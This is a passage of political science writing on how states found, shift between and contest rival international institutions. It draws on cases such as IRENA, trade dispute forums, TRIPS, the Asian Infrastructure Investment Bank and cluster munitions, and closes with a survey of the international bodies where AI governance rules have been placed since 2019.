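Koremenos and colleagues predicted that states would enforce agreements by excluding cheaters from membership, and were surprised when the prediction failed. States rarely expel one another, and the likely cheater is often the state whose participation matters most. Entry conditions were more useful for conveying information. According to one of the case studies, on NATO, strict conditions show which applicants are serious. They can also reassure an outsider such as Russia, because an alliance with aggressive plans would admit new members more freely.

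Control can be unequal in complicated ways. After the Second World War, the United States supplied the hard currency for the European Payments Union, a system for settling debts between European countries, and wanted a say in those countries' economic policies. The United States got a managing board that decided by majority, but the European governments limited the board's powers and kept the right to veto its decisions in the organization that ran the Marshall Plan.

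Under rational design, governments that quarrel over how to divide gains should bring in more members, because a larger group allows more trades. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's theory of capture expects a quarrel to split the membership instead. The two predictions are compatible if they are about different quarrels. Wider membership helps when all the states want an agreement but disagree about its terms. In the example of the three states, Low does not want a stricter policy at all, and adding members gives it nothing unless somebody pays it.

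In the mid-1990s, governments that wanted to ban land mines began talks with campaign groups outside the existing convention on conventional weapons. That convention's members decided by consensus, and its rules on mines were weak. The governments in the separate talks signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997, and it came into force less than two years later. They got the ban they wanted, but the United States, China and Russia opposed it, and it did not bind some of the world's largest armies.

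IRENA's founders wanted both control over the negotiations and a wide membership. They began with sympathetic governments, so that no opponent could block the talks, and opened the agency to all UN members once its statute was ready. They made substantial concessions to attract members. Scheer had wanted the agency to help develop standards, but the German government promised that the agency would not regulate anyone. Germany also left the location of the headquarters open to give governments a reason to join. Signatures rose from 75 to more than 130 by June 2009, but the United Arab Emirates won the headquarters for Abu Dhabi after offering $136 million over six years, against $11 million from Germany. Germany had not nominated a director-general, for fear of harming Bonn's bid to host the agency, and a French official got the post. Some German officials suspected France of wanting to steer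 the agency toward nuclear power.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, which had been skeptical of IRENA, then joined together and tried to restrict its budget and confine its work to developing countries. Each member has one vote in the agency's assembly, which takes important decisions by consensus, and the statute treats a consensus as reached if no more than two members object. Three objectors can therefore block a decision, and the four states had one more than they needed. They could also put pressure on the agency by withholding money. In 2010 it had a budget of $14 million but had received only about $5 million by June, and the United States and Japan were the largest of the members that withheld their contributions. The agency froze its spending, and extra money from the Emirates kept it going.

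The founders could have avoided this by admitting only enthusiastic countries, but IRENA would then have resembled the loose coalition of willing countries that Germany helped set up after the 2002 Johannesburg summit. Scheer thought nobody was meant to take that group seriously. A body intended to spread a technology needs the countries that have not yet adopted it, so the founders' situation was closer to the river example than to the simple one.

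### Staff as founders

The American political scientist Tana Johnson argues in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that the staff of existing international organizations regularly help plan new ones. They have reasons to protect the new staff from government interference, and they know from experience which rules allow it. Johnson compared a large number of organizations and found that governments have fewer ways to control those that international officials helped design.

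Staff have some advantages in these negotiations. They attend every meeting, while national delegates come and go, and they can draft the text everyone else works from. In terms of the three-state example, they share the right to propose. A government that cares little about the details may accept a draft that gives the new secretariat wide discretion rather than spend effort rewriting it.

This last possibility is also the main difficulty with Johnson's evidence. Governments may leave the design to officials when the subject is technical or matters little to them, and they would have imposed weak controls on such a body anyway. To separate this explanation from the effect of officials' participation, a researcher has to compare organizations of similar importance that differ in whether officials took part. Even then, officials may have chosen to help with the projects that governments were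 least likely to fight over.

In 1990 the WHO, UNICEF, the UN Development Programme, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to set up the Children's Vaccine Initiative. The WHO had at first resisted the idea. When it could no longer stop the initiative, it had the initiative placed under its authority, favored its own vaccine programs and announced in 1999 that it would close the initiative. In 2000 the critics founded a separate body, now called Gavi, with money from the Gates Foundation. Governments later held only ten of the 28 seats on Gavi's board, where the WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank also had seats. This is the weak government control that Johnson describes, but private donors and vaccine experts contributed to it as much as international officials did.

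UN officials helped design the joint UN program on AIDS, but donor governments used their control of the budget to limit the officials' choices. By the early 1990s, donors had lost confidence in the WHO's handling of the epidemic. Following a Swedish proposal, a task force of donors, developing countries, UN agencies and campaign groups designed a program run jointly by several agencies to replace the WHO's leadership. Morse and Keohane note that the agencies may have accepted the plan only because the donors threatened to spend their money elsewhere.

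By contrast, the existing agency's staff opposed IRENA, and German ministry officials wrote its first plans. IRENA's members kept close control of what it does. The German proposal promised that members would decide all its activities and that it would stay out of a country's energy policy unless asked. Johnson's argument would lead us to expect this, but the wish to reassure hesitant governments explains it equally well.

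### Control or honest disagreement

Capture is hard to tell apart from plain disagreement about policy. In the three-state example, Low might want a policy of 20 because its coal companies pay for election campaigns, or because its voters think 20 is right. Low casts the same veto either way, and Middle and High have the same reason to found another body. The example therefore can't show whether capture has any effect that disagreement would not.

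Van de Graaf partly avoids the problem by treating an institution as captured if the challengers believe it is. This makes sense as a description of motives, but it weakens the theory, because most governments that keep losing an argument can find somebody who thinks the other side controls the forum. The claim that states leave institutions they believe to be captured is then close to the claim that states leave institutions they are unhappy with.

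The IEA's officials had a case on the merits. Claude Mandil, who ran the agency from 2003 to 2007, told Van de Graaf that renewables were a means to secure energy and a stable climate. He thought agencies dedicated to one type of energy become lobbies for it. Van de Graaf concedes that IRENA could be as guilty of this as the IEA. The IEA's wind forecasts were far too low twice running, which is consistent with a bias toward fossil fuels, but also with a cautious assumption that governments would not adopt new subsidies. A better test would compare them with forecasts made in the same years by people with no ties to the fuel industry. If those were just as low, capture would not be needed to explain the IEA's errors.

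Around the time IRENA was founded, a group of large economies set up a partnership on energy efficiency and housed its secretariat at the IEA in Paris. But the partnership had its own budget and did not answer to the IEA's governing board. Like renewable energy, efficiency reduces sales of oil, gas and coal, so an agency controlled by those industries would have been a bad choice to run the partnership. Its independence suggests that the founders shared some of Germany's doubts, or at least saw no reason to risk giving the IEA control.

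The role of control is easier to see when the old and new institutions have similar policies. In 2016 China and 56 other founding members opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends for the same kinds of project as the World Bank and financed several of its early projects jointly with the World Bank. China had less than 5 percent of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm but more than a quarter at the new bank, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Since the two banks were willing to back the same projects, dissatisfaction with the division of votes can explain the decision to found a new one much better than disagreement about lending can.

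The Trump administration and the oil industry have since made the opposite complaint to Germany's, that the IEA pays too much attention to climate change. Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) quotes Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, as saying that the United States will either reform the agency or leave it. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funds, but this has evidently not given it control over the agency's forecasts. The administration has also rejected IRENA, which Arbiterz's *US Withdraws From 66 International Organisations* lists among the bodies that the United States was leaving under a presidential memorandum of January 2026.

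The agency may have changed enough since 2009 that both complaints were fair when they were made. They can be checked by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Germany's side could show that the wind industry had reached the agency's forecast for 2020 sixteen years early. The American complaint would need similar evidence, such as a run of forecasts that put renewables too high or oil demand too low.

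## Going elsewhere: rival forums and the threat to leave

The United States has threatened to leave the International Energy Agency, but a government that is unhappy with an institution can often stay a member and take its next problem to another one that covers the same subject. In trade, for example, many WTO members have also signed regional agreements with their own procedures for settling disputes.

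### Where to bring a trade dispute

Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government choosing between a NAFTA panel and the WTO considers the precedent a ruling would set as well as its chance of winning. A regional ruling affects only the government's dealings with its regional partners, while a WTO ruling affects its trade with every WTO member. Panels usually follow earlier reasoning, although neither kind of ruling formally binds them.

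Suppose a win is worth 10 to the complaining government in either forum. It expects to use a WTO precedent against other countries six times, gaining 1 each time, and expects other countries to use it against its own laws nine times, losing 1 each time. The WTO case is then worth 7. If a regional precedent would help and hurt it about equally, the regional case is worth 10, and the government files there. If it instead expected to use the WTO precedent nine times and have it used against its own laws six times, the WTO case would be worth 13, and it would file at the WTO. A government whose own laws closely resemble the one it wants to challenge may lose more from a precedent in either forum than it gains from winning, in which case it doesn't file at all.

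Busch considers two disputes. Mexico used NAFTA to challenge emergency American tariffs on brooms. The United States used the WTO to challenge Canadian rules against "split-run" magazines, which are American magazines reissued in Canada with Canadian advertisements. A WTO ruling on magazines could help Washington challenge cultural protection in other countries too. But NAFTA exempted cultural industries from many of its rules, so the United States also had a weaker legal case there, and the simple guess that states file where they are more likely to win predicts the same choice. The broom case is a better test because both forums had rules on emergency tariffs. A government that may want to use such tariffs itself has a reason to keep a precedent against them regional.

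Some governments can block a forum as well as choose one. Around 2000, Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel on its access to the American sugar market, and the United States never let the panel form. Mexico then taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt sales of American corn syrup. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO. Mexico replied that the dispute belonged under NAFTA, but the WTO's judges ruled for the United States, and nobody ever ruled on Mexico's original complaint.

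Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, adds that the hardest trade issues tend to end up at the WTO, because its rules limit what governments can do to pressure one another outside it. Governments settle easier issues elsewhere, so a low success rate at the WTO would be weak evidence of how well it settles disputes.

Forum shopping leaves the rules of both forums unchanged. Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, distinguish it from two strategies that groups of states use to change the rules. In regime shifting, the group challenges one body by moving an issue to another existing body. In competitive regime creation, it does so by founding a new one.

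### How a blocked reform leads to a rival

Morse and Keohane call both strategies "contested multilateralism". They start with a coalition that has tried and failed to change a body from inside. The result then depends on up to three questions. The first is whether the coalition has an outside option, meaning another body, existing or new, that would serve it reasonably well. If it does, the second is whether the other members believe it would use that option. If they do, the third is whether any veto player, a state or bureaucracy whose consent is needed, blocks the change anyway.

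| Outside option? | Threat believed? | Veto player blocks reform? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | the old body carries on unchanged |
| yes | yes | no | the old body reforms |
| yes | yes | yes | a rival is possible |
| yes | no | – | a rival is possible |

In the last row, a coalition whose threat to leave nobody believes is as likely to build a rival as one blocked by a veto. Coalitions have good reason to exaggerate their options, so members who like the old rules may doubt a real threat and offer nothing, and the coalition then leaves. In the second row, a threat that works produces a reform and no new body, so a count of rival institutions misses the cases in which the option to leave had the most effect.

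The Security Council's al-Qaida sanctions list shows how members' behavior changes once they believe a threat. From 2002 Sweden and others objected to the way the list worked, but they had no other forum to turn to. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, sued in the EU's courts in December 2001, lost in 2005 and appealed. In January 2008 an adviser to the Court of Justice concluded that the EU regulation enforcing the sanctions violated his rights. The Council still did little, although two of its permanent members, France and Britain, were bound by EU law. Morse and Keohane infer that the Council's members did not take the risk of an adverse ruling seriously enough.

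Later that year the Court struck the regulation down. In December 2009 the Council created the office of the independent reviewer, an idea Denmark had proposed in 2005 and few people at the UN had expected to succeed. At first the reviewer could only send observations to the Council's committee. A second European ruling followed in September 2010, and in June 2011 the Council agreed that the reviewer's recommendation to remove someone would stand unless the whole committee opposed it.

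The timing fits the decision path well, though fear of terrorism had also eased by then. The case is less convincing as an example of a rival forum. Morse and Keohane accept that the Court ranks below the Council rather than alongside it, so the case borders on non-compliance.

They also suggest that rivals should be most common after major crises, where several bodies already have overlapping authority, where reform needs unanimity, and where members have handed work to independent staff. They leave these propositions for others to test. The vaccine dispute at the WHO fits the last proposition, about independent staff. Critics first tried to move the vaccine initiative to the World Bank. The WHO blocked the move, perhaps without realizing how dissatisfied the critics were, and they went on to found what is now Gavi.

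### Two moves over patents

In the late 1970s, American companies began pressing for stronger patent protection abroad. The natural forum was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the main patent treaty. But each member has one vote there, and developing countries wanted to lower the standards that applied to them. The United States and other rich countries therefore took the subject to GATT's Uruguay Round, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stronger protection.

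Developing countries misjudged the move. The declaration that opened the round in 1986 promised not to prejudice work done elsewhere, and they expected talks mostly about counterfeit goods. The United States pushed for much more and threatened trade sanctions against countries that resisted. The result was the 1994 agreement on intellectual property known as TRIPS, which is almost identical to a draft by GATT's secretariat. It sets minimum standards for every WTO member, and members can enforce them through the WTO's dispute procedure. Governments that disliked it could not reject it without losing the rest of the trade package. WIPO was soon helping countries comply with an agreement negotiated elsewhere, though it regained some influence when the WTO's later talks stalled.

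Developing countries then shifted forums too. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer 2004) describes how they took their objections to biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, four other areas of international law whose aims were closer to their interests. There they questioned the TRIPS rules and developed competing principles. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer 2009) extends the analysis to national law. A government that can point to two sets of international principles has more room when it writes its own patent rules.

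Some of what states had pursued in other forums later reached the WTO. In November 2001 its members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. In 2003 they made it easier for countries that can't manufacture medicines to import cheap copies, and an amendment made this permanent in 2017. Regime shifting was only part of the cause. The AIDS epidemic had turned drug prices into a public scandal, and in 2001 pharmaceutical companies dropped an embarrassing lawsuit against South Africa.

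Still, the two moves had unequal results. The rich countries got binding minimum standards backed by penalties, while the developing countries got a declaration and an exception. A coalition that can withhold access to a large market can punish states that ignore a new forum's rules, which a coalition with a majority in a UN body usually can't do.

### A rival treaty on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The existing convention on conventional weapons worked by consensus, and its review conferences up to 2006 produced no ban. Norway then led separate talks, as the campaigners against landmines had done a decade earlier, and governments signed a new treaty in Oslo in December 2008. In Morse and Keohane's terms, veto players blocked reform of the old convention, and the coalition had a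 workable outside option because it could ban the weapons among its own members. The United States, China and Russia opposed the new treaty.

Parties to the old convention returned to the subject in 2011, when the United States supported a weaker set of rules that would have banned some older cluster munitions. About fifty governments, many of them members of the Oslo treaty, objected because they feared that a weaker rule would make the remaining weapons look acceptable. The proposal failed. The consensus rule that had driven the coalition to negotiate elsewhere now helped it block the compromise. The large military powers therefore accepted no new limits, though they might conceivably have accepted some if there had been a single forum. Lithuania, worried about Russia, left the Oslo treaty in 2025.

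### Why joining proves little

Lloyd Gruber, an American political scientist, argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a government may join an institution that has made it worse off. This can happen when a powerful group can go ahead without the others, an ability he calls "go-it-alone power". A long list of members, which new bodies often cite as evidence that they are useful, may therefore not show that every member has benefited.

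Suppose three countries each gain 10 a year from trading with one another. Two of them then sign an agreement to favor each other's goods.

| | Each founder | Third country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the agreement | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| two countries sign | 13 | 5 | 31 |
| the third joins | 14 | 7 | 35 |

The third country joins because 7 is better than 5. It signs voluntarily and might even campaign for admission, but it would have preferred the old situation, which gave it 10. The total has risen here, but if the founders ended up with 11 each instead of 14, it would fall to 29, and all three governments would still have signed by choice.

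One of Gruber's cases is NAFTA. The United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in 1988, which gave Canadian exporters an advantage over Mexican ones. Mexico had long avoided free trade with its neighbor, and on Gruber's account it asked for an agreement mainly because it could no longer return to the conditions that existed before 1988. Canada then joined the talks to protect the gains it had already made. The Uruguay Round put countries that would have preferred to keep the old GATT in a similar position.

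The argument is hard to prove in a given case, because reluctant and eager governments both sign. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, also wanted to attract foreign investors and to make his market reforms difficult for a successor to reverse, so by his own standards he may have gained. A researcher would need to know what Mexican officials wanted before 1988, but the officials had changed by 1990. The same caution applies to IRENA, whose early critics mostly joined once they could no longer prevent its creation.

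Gruber's mechanism also requires that the founders can gain by going ahead without the others, and that this leaves the others worse off. The cluster munitions coalition met only the first condition. States with large armies faced some criticism but little else for staying out, so they did not join.

### Where leaving is easy and where it is hard

The value of an outside option depends partly on the field. *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt, 2021) summarizes the results of Phillip Lipscy's comparison of fields in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017). Leaving is hard where a body becomes much more valuable with each additional member, where founding another is expensive, or where states can't easily use two at once. When power shifts among their members, bodies in such fields adjust voting shares more slowly than bodies in fields where founding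 a competitor is fairly cheap and states can belong to both.

The IMF and the World Bank are useful to compare because they have nearly the same members and began with similar voting rules. The IMF lends to countries that can't pay their foreign bills. That takes a very large pool of money, and other creditors often wait for the IMF's judgment before they lend, so a second fund is hard to start. Development lending is easier to enter, because a few governments can set up a bank and start financing roads. Japan, whose economy had grown quickly, became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in the 1980s but did not become joint second at the IMF until the 1990s.

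After the 1997 financial crisis, East Asian governments created a regional arrangement, the Chiang Mai Initiative, to lend to members in trouble. A member can borrow most of its share only if it also has an IMF program, which ties the arrangement to the body it might have replaced. Members have avoided borrowing from the initiative and have built up their own reserves instead.

China founded its own development bank, although by the same reasoning the World Bank should have satisfied it without much trouble. Everyone knew China could afford to found one, and the World Bank's other members had a reason to offer it more votes. Before that, in 2010, they had raised the voting share of developing and transition countries from 42.6 to 47.2 percent.

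### A costly rival as a signal

Faude and Parizek attribute this to a lack of information. Defenders of the old rules may know that the challengers could leave but not how badly they want to. They can't tell from complaints, because every challenger complains and has little to lose by doing so. Founding a rival costs money, damages the founder's reputation, and reduces what both sides gain from cooperation while the two sets of rules compete, so a government that does it anyway shows that it is serious.

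Suppose the defenders get 8 a year from the old body and the challengers get 4. The challengers give up 2 to found a rival, and each side then gets only 3 a year. After three years the two bodies reconcile their rules, and each side then gets 6 a year.

| | Defenders, per year | Challengers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| old body alone | 8 | 4 |
| two competing bodies | 3 | 3 |
| after they reconcile | 6 | 6 |

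By the end of the third year, the challengers have given up 5 compared with staying put, because they lose 1 a year and also paid the founding cost. They need another two and a half years to earn it back, so a government that looks only five years ahead would not leave. The defenders can therefore infer from the decision that the challengers look further ahead than that. Agreeing on 6 each at the start would have saved the defenders 9 and the challengers 11. The defenders held out because they would have kept their 8 if the threat had been empty.

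Faude and Parizek use a diagram of how far each side adjusts its behavior to suit the other, and a computer simulation of the two sides over many rounds. In their model, the move to a rival forum at first leaves the two sides worse off together, and usually separately too. They gain only later, and only if both make concessions. Because the two sides will still argue over whose rules should change more, Faude and Parizek expect small reciprocal steps instead of one grand settlement.

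### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China and 21 other Asian governments signed the first agreement on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in October 2014. China said that the region needed more money for infrastructure, and one estimate put the need at about $8 trillion from 2010 to 2020. Faude and Parizek point out that China could have met more of this need cheaply by paying more into the Asian Development Bank or by using its own state lenders. They read the costlier choice as a message about votes at the World Bank. The choice was also risky, because the United States urged its allies to stay out and nobody knew how many would join until Britain and other European countries did so in 2015.

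Critics expected the new bank to lend without the World Bank's environmental and social conditions, and expected borrowers to play the two banks off against each other. Faude and Parizek find little sign of either in its first years. A former senior World Bank lawyer guided the drafting of its charter, which follows the World Bank's closely. By July 2019 the new bank had financed 55 percent of its approved projects jointly with other development banks. The World Bank led the supervision of the projects they financed together.

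This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate, but weaker evidence that the signal works. According to the theory, the costly move should make the defenders give way. Faude and Parizek acknowledge that in their case the Chinese side did most of the adjusting. It began doing so before the bank opened, because European governments made this a condition of joining. They also accept that a rival built to fit the old body sends a weaker signal than one built to clash with it.

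A change in votes would be better evidence. After a five-year delay, the US Congress approved a reform of IMF voting shares in December 2015, a month before the new bank opened. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to raise China's share of the votes at its main lending arm from about 4.5 to about 5.7 percent. Both dates fit the theory, but neither change was large, and governments had agreed on the IMF reform in 2010. China's large share of the votes in the new bank also suggests a simpler motive, that it wanted a bank it could control. Faude and Parizek could reply that China had both motives. That is plausible, but then the bank's founding is weaker evidence of how much China wanted reform elsewhere.

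### Trade in genetically modified organisms

In the second case, the United States and Europe disagreed about how to handle risk. American regulators treat genetically modified crops much like conventional ones. The EU follows the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict a product before science has shown it to be harmful. WTO rules generally demand scientific evidence for such restrictions, so importing countries that favored caution took the subject to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The United States and Canada tried and failed to bring it back to the WTO at its 1999 Seattle meeting. In 2000 the convention's members adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which allows precautionary restrictions.

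The conflict then hurt both sides, as the model predicts. Exporters faced a divided market, and every country had to deal with two sets of rules. Faude and Parizek argue that the two bodies later moved closer together. The protocol requires advance consent from the importing country, but this requirement doesn't cover a large part of the trade. For the WTO, they cite a 2006 ruling in a complaint against the EU by the United States, Canada and Argentina, which they interpret as accepting that governments may take precautions where the science is uncertain.

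That reading is generous, because the EU lost the case. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals and that several member states' bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, because not all WTO members belong to it. The ruling left some room for precaution when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the WTO's agreement on food safety had already allowed provisional measures of that kind. The result can fairly be described as two sets of rules whose scope overlaps less than it might have, but it is harder to show that the importers' move to another forum changed the WTO.

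Faude and Parizek present the cases as a check on whether their argument is plausible, not as a full test. They say it applies only if the two sides are about equally powerful and fairly united, the deadlock comes from doubts about the challengers' resolve, and both sides are willing to make concessions afterwards. They concede that few cases currently meet these conditions. The cluster munitions treaty does not, because its supporters could never match the military powers that stayed out.

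### Rivals that entrench division

The opposing view is that states mostly use overlapping bodies to avoid obligations. Faude and Parizek attribute it to the American political scientist Daniel Drezner, who gives four reasons to expect less cooperation. Competing rules make it less clear which one everybody should follow, and they make cheating harder to detect. They also weaken the feeling that any one rule binds, since a government that breaks it can usually cite another. Finally, they make compliance more work, which matters most for poor countries with few lawyers and diplomats. Powerful states have the resources to keep track of every forum and choose among them.

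Drezner's account fits the 2011 failure on cluster munitions and the sweetener dispute, where the United States stalled one forum and won in the other, but it fits the Asian bank badly. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, expect rivalry to have both good and bad consequences, and examine whether it helps or harms the development of something like constitutional limits on international bodies. The Kadi rulings are an example of a good consequence, because they gave people on the Security Council's list a procedure they had lacked.

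The mixture of cases has also drawn criticism of the concept. De Búrca (2016), in *Contested or competitive multilateralism?*, asks what it adds to a literature that already describes regime complexes, the fragmentation of international law, and coexisting legal orders. The question is fair, because Morse and Keohane apply one label to a court that refuses to enforce a rule, a treaty that bans a weapon and a fund that pays for vaccines. They say they are offering a description, not an explanation. De Búrca's alternative term, "competitive", also suits some cases better than "contested", such as the relationship between the WHO and Gavi, since the WHO has a seat on Gavi's board.

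Their most useful contribution is probably the decision path, which does not depend on the label. It separates coalitions that leave because nobody believed them from those that leave because somebody blocked them. Better information could have kept only the first kind from leaving, and Faude and Parizek's theory covers only that kind.

### When states shift and when they create

Henning and Pratt examine how an unhappy coalition's options depend on whether some bodies accept another's right to set the rules, and on how distinct the bodies' tasks are. A coalition can move between bodies that do much the same work, but if each does something different, it has to found a new one. Moving and founding are both harder when there is a leading body, because the others will hesitate to adopt rules that contradict it.

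| Does one body lead? | Are tasks distinct? | What dissatisfied states are likely to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | argue inside the existing bodies | financial regulation |
| yes | no | shift more often than create | peacekeeping |
| no | yes | create more often than shift | climate change |
| no | no | both | plant genetic resources |

In financial regulation, the Financial Stability Board coordinates separate bodies for banking, securities and accounting. Emerging economies have complained about their lack of influence there but have not set up alternatives. In peacekeeping, regional organizations do work similar to the UN's, but they rely on its money and legal approval, which limits how far they can go against it.

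Henning, Pratt and several colleagues checked the scheme against eight sets of institutions and found that most behaved as expected. One exception was lending to euro-area countries after 2010. Under the scheme, several bodies with similar tasks and no agreed leader should have produced weak compliance, but the borrowing governments changed their policies a good deal because the creditor states made the institutions work together. A leading institution can also lose its position. UNESCO dominated education in the 1960s, but rich countries later moved money and attention to the World Bank and the OECD, whose decisions suited them better.

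The scheme depends on classifying each field correctly, and development lending is hard to classify. The World Bank is the senior body and the regional banks do similar work, which would put the field in the second row. The scheme would then predict that China would move its business to the Asian Development Bank. But Japan and the United States are the largest shareholders there, so China would have had the same complaint after moving. A body that does similar work is a substitute only for a government that would have enough say in it.

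Governments can also redraw the boundaries between tasks. Patents and trade looked like separate subjects until companies and governments seeking stronger patents argued that weak protection abroad was a barrier to trade. Before that argument succeeded, GATT was no substitute for WIPO, and an observer using the table would not have expected patent negotiations to move to GATT.

For new problems, Henning and Pratt expect the last row to be the usual starting point, because governments set up bodies without settling how they will relate to the older ones. They think such arrangements are unstable. Over time, they expect some bodies to gain authority over the others, or each to settle into a narrower task, unless governments keep reopening the dispute. Their examples include patents on AIDS drugs and trade in genetically modified crops. The patent example is more convincing, because the WTO's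 members eventually amended their own agreement, while the United States has still not joined the Cartagena Protocol.

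## Where international AI rules have been placed so far

Governments began writing international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019, when no existing organization was the obvious place for them. The OECD had gathered a group of AI experts, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, was setting up a committee on AI. Two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, were also interested. Governments have since written rules in several of these organizations and founded new bodies.

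| Year | Decision | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD principles on AI | select | several bodies were plausible, and the OECD's convention stayed the same |
| 2020 | Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | create | new terms of reference, but no treaty |
| 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | select | as with the OECD |
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima process | use | leaders added AI to the agenda of a meeting they already held |
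| 2023 | AI summits | create | a new series of meetings without a treaty or secretariat |
| 2024 | GPAI merged into the OECD's work | change | members rewrote GPAI's terms |
| 2024 | Council of Europe convention | select, then create | an existing body, but a new treaty with its own conference |
| 2024 | network of AI safety institutes | create | a new informal group |
| 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | use | the General Assembly set up both under the existing Charter |
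| 2026 | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | create | a new treaty organization |

"Use" and "select" are hard to distinguish here, because governments never agreed on a default body for AI. Creation is easier to recognize, and four of the ten decisions clearly created something new. Three of those four needed no treaty, and none of the ten amended an organization's founding treaty.

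### The OECD and the Global Partnership

The OECD's members adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, joined them. The principles are a recommendation and are not legally binding. Under them, AI systems should respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, secure and accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The work of an organisation of mostly rich democracies therefore reached governments that could not have joined it. OECD members revised their principles in 2024.

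In 2018 Canada and France proposed an expert panel on AI modeled on the UN's climate panel. In June 2020 they and 13 other founders, including the EU and the United States, launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brought governments together with researchers and companies to work on practical projects. The founders wrote new terms of reference and gave GPAI a council of ministers, but they put its secretariat at the OECD. The energy-efficiency partnership at the International Energy Agency had a similar arrangement.

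By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, most of them OECD countries that were paying for two sets of meetings on AI. In July the members merged GPAI's work with the OECD's in a joint partnership of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore were the six members from outside the OECD. Unlike in the replacements described earlier, such as the WTO's absorption of GATT, the older body took in the newer one, which was four years old.

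UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Like the OECD's recommendation, it isn't binding, but UNESCO has far more members than the OECD. The United States was not one of the 193 because it had left UNESCO, and it did not return until 2023.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe has 46 members and a long record of writing human rights treaties. Its AI committee included the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the resulting treaty for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. Parties must assess the risks AI systems pose to "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" and give people a way to complain. The rules apply to public authorities. For private companies, each party can either apply the same rules or deal with the risks in another way. Parties may exempt national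 security.

Adopting the AI convention was routine for the Council of Europe, whose members have adopted more than 200 treaties under the same statute. But countries from any region can join the convention, and it sets up a conference of its parties to oversee it. So governments used an existing organization to create a new institution.

The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the first day. The European Commission has proposed that the EU conclude the convention, which is the EU's equivalent of ratifying it (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in the summer of 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified.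 The convention had therefore not taken effect nearly two years after it was first signed.

In 2024, EU members also adopted the AI Act, a regulation that binds companies selling AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. Like any other EU regulation, it is a case of states using an existing institution. It is the only one of these texts backed by heavy fines.

### The G7, the summits and the safety institutes

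At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7 started talks on the most advanced AI systems. In October they published a voluntary code of conduct for the companies that build them. The companies are supposed to test their systems for dangers before and after release, report on what the systems can do and protect them against theft. The G7 has no staff to monitor compliance, so in 2025 the OECD began to collect companies' reports on how they apply the code.

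Two days after the code came out, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration, as did the EU. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summits fit Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal body. Each host sets the agenda, which has changed considerably. Safety came first at Bletchley Park, while the Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement.

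In Seoul, several governments agreed to link the new public institutes that test advanced AI models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint tests, for example to check whether two institutes get the same result when they examine the same model. The British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The network did the same that December and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

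### The UN panel and dialogue

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 experts to advise on how the world should govern AI. Some people had called for an agency with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The experts' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not propose one at that stage. The experts had heard predictions ranging from great abundance to human extinction and could not tell which were right. They thought the more urgent needs were a common scientific understanding and some coordination among the many efforts already under way, and that a small office in the UN Secretariat and a few light bodies could meet them. But they wrote that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

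The experts also counted which countries had taken part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, GPAI and the first two summits. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The sample slightly exaggerates the exclusion because it leaves out UN bodies such as UNESCO, whose recommendation covers nearly every country. Still, it shows that much of the early rule-making took place in meetings that most governments did not attend.

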